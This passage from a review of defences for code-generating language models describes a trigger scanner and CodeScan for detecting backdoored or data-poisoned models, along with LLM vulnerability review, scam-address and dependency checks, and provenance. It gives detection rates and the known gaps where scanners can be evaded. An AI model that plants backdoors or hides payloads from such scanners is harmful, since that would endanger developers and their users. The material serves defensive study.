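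$$L(x)=w_1L_{\text{attention}}+w_2L_{\text{entropy}}+w_3L_{\text{divergence}}$$

where the $w$s are weights and a low score suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. For a real trigger this is unusually little, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token:

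$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

This is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and a trigger for a fixed output brings it close to zero. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41, the trigger produced a fixed sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when given the trigger, and the scanner detected five. It recovered all or much of the trigger in four of the six. In another, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner can succeed with an incomplete trigger because parts of the trigger also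 activate many backdoors.

Insecure code is harder to detect because the model still has to respond to the request. Its answers vary, so the signs in attention and entropy are weaker. The last step uses the security scanner CodeQL to count vulnerabilities, so the count won't rise if CodeQL has no rule for the planted flaw.

The scanner has other limits that matter for coding assistants. It requires the model's weights, so a customer of a closed service can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked mainly for fixed triggers, whereas a backdoored code model might respond to a whole type of file or project. They downloaded two of their 47 backdoored models and made the other 45 by fine-tuning on poison examples in the same chat format that step 1 uses to extract them. A few hundred poison documents from the main training run may be much harder to recover, because they lie among billions of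 others and have no chat markers.

Measures against copying may also conflict with the scan. If differential privacy or training like ParaPO's stops a model from reproducing its training examples but leaves the backdoor in place, step 1 has less reproduced text to use. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not scan models trained in these ways.

A second scanner, CodeScan, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Yan, Arora and colleagues designed it for code models that the user can query but not inspect (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). It relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to complete the payload when given the payload's first token, even without the trigger.

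A CodeScan user names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 ordinary pieces of code that a clean model would continue securely. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each piece, lets the model being tested continue them, and repeats this for every token in a vocabulary. It then compares the structure of the continuations line by line, ignoring names and values, because a payload's variable names may differ each time. If one structure dominates, a language model judges whether it contains the vulnerability. The structural comparison takes about 0.003 seconds per token and filters out most of what the language model would otherwise have to judge.

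| | Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | CodeScan (Yan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights | The model's output |
| Knowledge needed | A way to recognise the kind of harm | The type of vulnerability and 20 suitable prompts |
| What it recovers | The trigger | The insecure code |
| Poisoned models detected | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 84 of 84 |
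| False alarms on clean models | 0 of 13, in the fixed-output test | 2 of 27 |
| How the researchers planted the pattern | Fine-tuning, in the 45 models they made themselves | Fine-tuning |

The CodeScan figures are for models with about 7 billion parameters and three types of vulnerability. The paper's precision scores imply that the recovered code was the planted code in 81 of the 84 cases. A scan took just under an hour on average. CodeScan also works on poisoning without a trigger, and in one series of tests it found the payload even when there was too little poison for the attack to work reliably. But a user who names the wrong vulnerabilities will miss the planted one. In one model with three different payloads for the same vulnerability, CodeScan found only two of them.

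False alarms could be a problem if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a public site hosts 1,000 models and one is poisoned. At CodeScan's false-alarm rate of 7.4%, a scan of all 1,000 would flag the poisoned model and about 74 clean ones, and checking for more types of vulnerability would add more false alarms. A false alarm could still help users if the model keeps writing the same insecure code because it learned from outdated files.

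### Checks that work whatever the cause

A security check on the finished code can catch a flaw whether the model copied it, learned it from poisoned data or made the mistake itself. Rule-based scanners miss many flaws, as the test on Copilot's code showed, and a poisoner can disguise a flaw to get past them. Yan and colleagues tested whether language models do better, using 300 short samples of vulnerable code. GPT-4 had written half of them to get past rule-based scanners and half to get past GPT-4 itself. Asked to list any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 found the flaw in 36% of the first half and 12% of the second. GPT-5 mini found it in about 95% of each half.

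This is a large improvement, but the samples were short and all of them had a flaw, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Yan and colleagues trace most of CodeScan's errors to the language model, which sometimes misclassified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable. Flaws that depend on how a whole project will be used are harder to find than flaws within a few lines. Poisoners can use newer models too. CodeScan did detect a payload that the researchers had disguised with GPT-5, but that was a single attack on one model.

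General content filters are a poor substitute for a specific check. In the Scam2Prompt study, Chen and colleagues tested several on code with scam addresses. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the requests and detected at most 0.7% of the malicious code from any model. Of 3,452 malicious outputs, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. These tools mostly look for harmful language, and a script with a scam address looks like ordinary code.

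Telling the model to be careful helped more. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check every address in its code and return only the word "unsafe" if it found a bad one. On the study's stress-test requests, its rate fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. Adding worked examples to the prompt or splitting the task into smaller steps made no difference.

Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler check: before the user sees the code, a program extracts every address from it and looks each one up in databases of malicious sites. The check would have caught every case in the study, since such databases had flagged the addresses in the first place. It would miss scams not yet listed, and one major blocklist added 62 domains only after the researchers reported them. It would also miss the invented domains in Unit 42's study, which criminals registered weeks after a model suggested them. A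 developer could reduce that risk by rejecting unregistered domains and repeating the check before each release.

The same approach works for dependencies, the outside packages that a program installs. A tool can refuse any package that isn't on a team's approved list, doesn't exist in the official registry, or has a known vulnerability. These checks don't help when the package is legitimate but the suggested code uses it insecurely, as with the outdated encryption mode in the early poisoning experiments.

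Data provenance, a record of where each training file came from and when the developer collected it, helps once someone has found a planted pattern. The developer can use the record to trace the files behind the pattern, check what else came from the same source, and leave those files out of the next training run. The record also makes a proper control model possible, but it does not show whether a file is harmful. Keeping such a record may become harder because developers, as Meeus and colleagues point out, increasingly train on users' coding sessions as well as public repositories.

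The table shows how each measure affects the three problems. "Untested" means none of the experiments described above measured the effect, and a dash means the measure does not address the problem.

| Measure | Verbatim copying | Functional copying | Planted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual deduplication | Should help, since textual copies strongly predict it | Untested; textual copies hardly predict it | Untested; varied files may pass |
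| Semantic deduplication | Untested | Untested, but recommended by Meeus and colleagues | Untested; varied files may pass |
| Filter for public code | Blocks or labels long matches; share caught unknown | Untested; rewritten code should pass | Untested; short payloads should pass |
| Differential privacy in fine-tuning | Large reduction for most types of snippet | Untested | Untested; weak guarantee against many documents |
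| ParaPO | Reduced in prose; untested in code | Untested; might increase it | Untested |
| Suppressing known functions | Reduced | Reduced, perhaps partly in appearance | Untested |
| Trigger scanner | – | – | Detected 41 of 47 backdoored models |
| CodeScan | – | – | Detected 84 of 84 fine-tuned models |
| Security analysis by a language model | – | – | Found about 95% of disguised flaws in short samples |
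| Address check | – | – | Untested on planted addresses; a search agent cut scam addresses from 50% to 29% |
| Dependency check | – | – | Untested |
| Data provenance | Untested | Untested | Untested; helps to trace a pattern after discovery |
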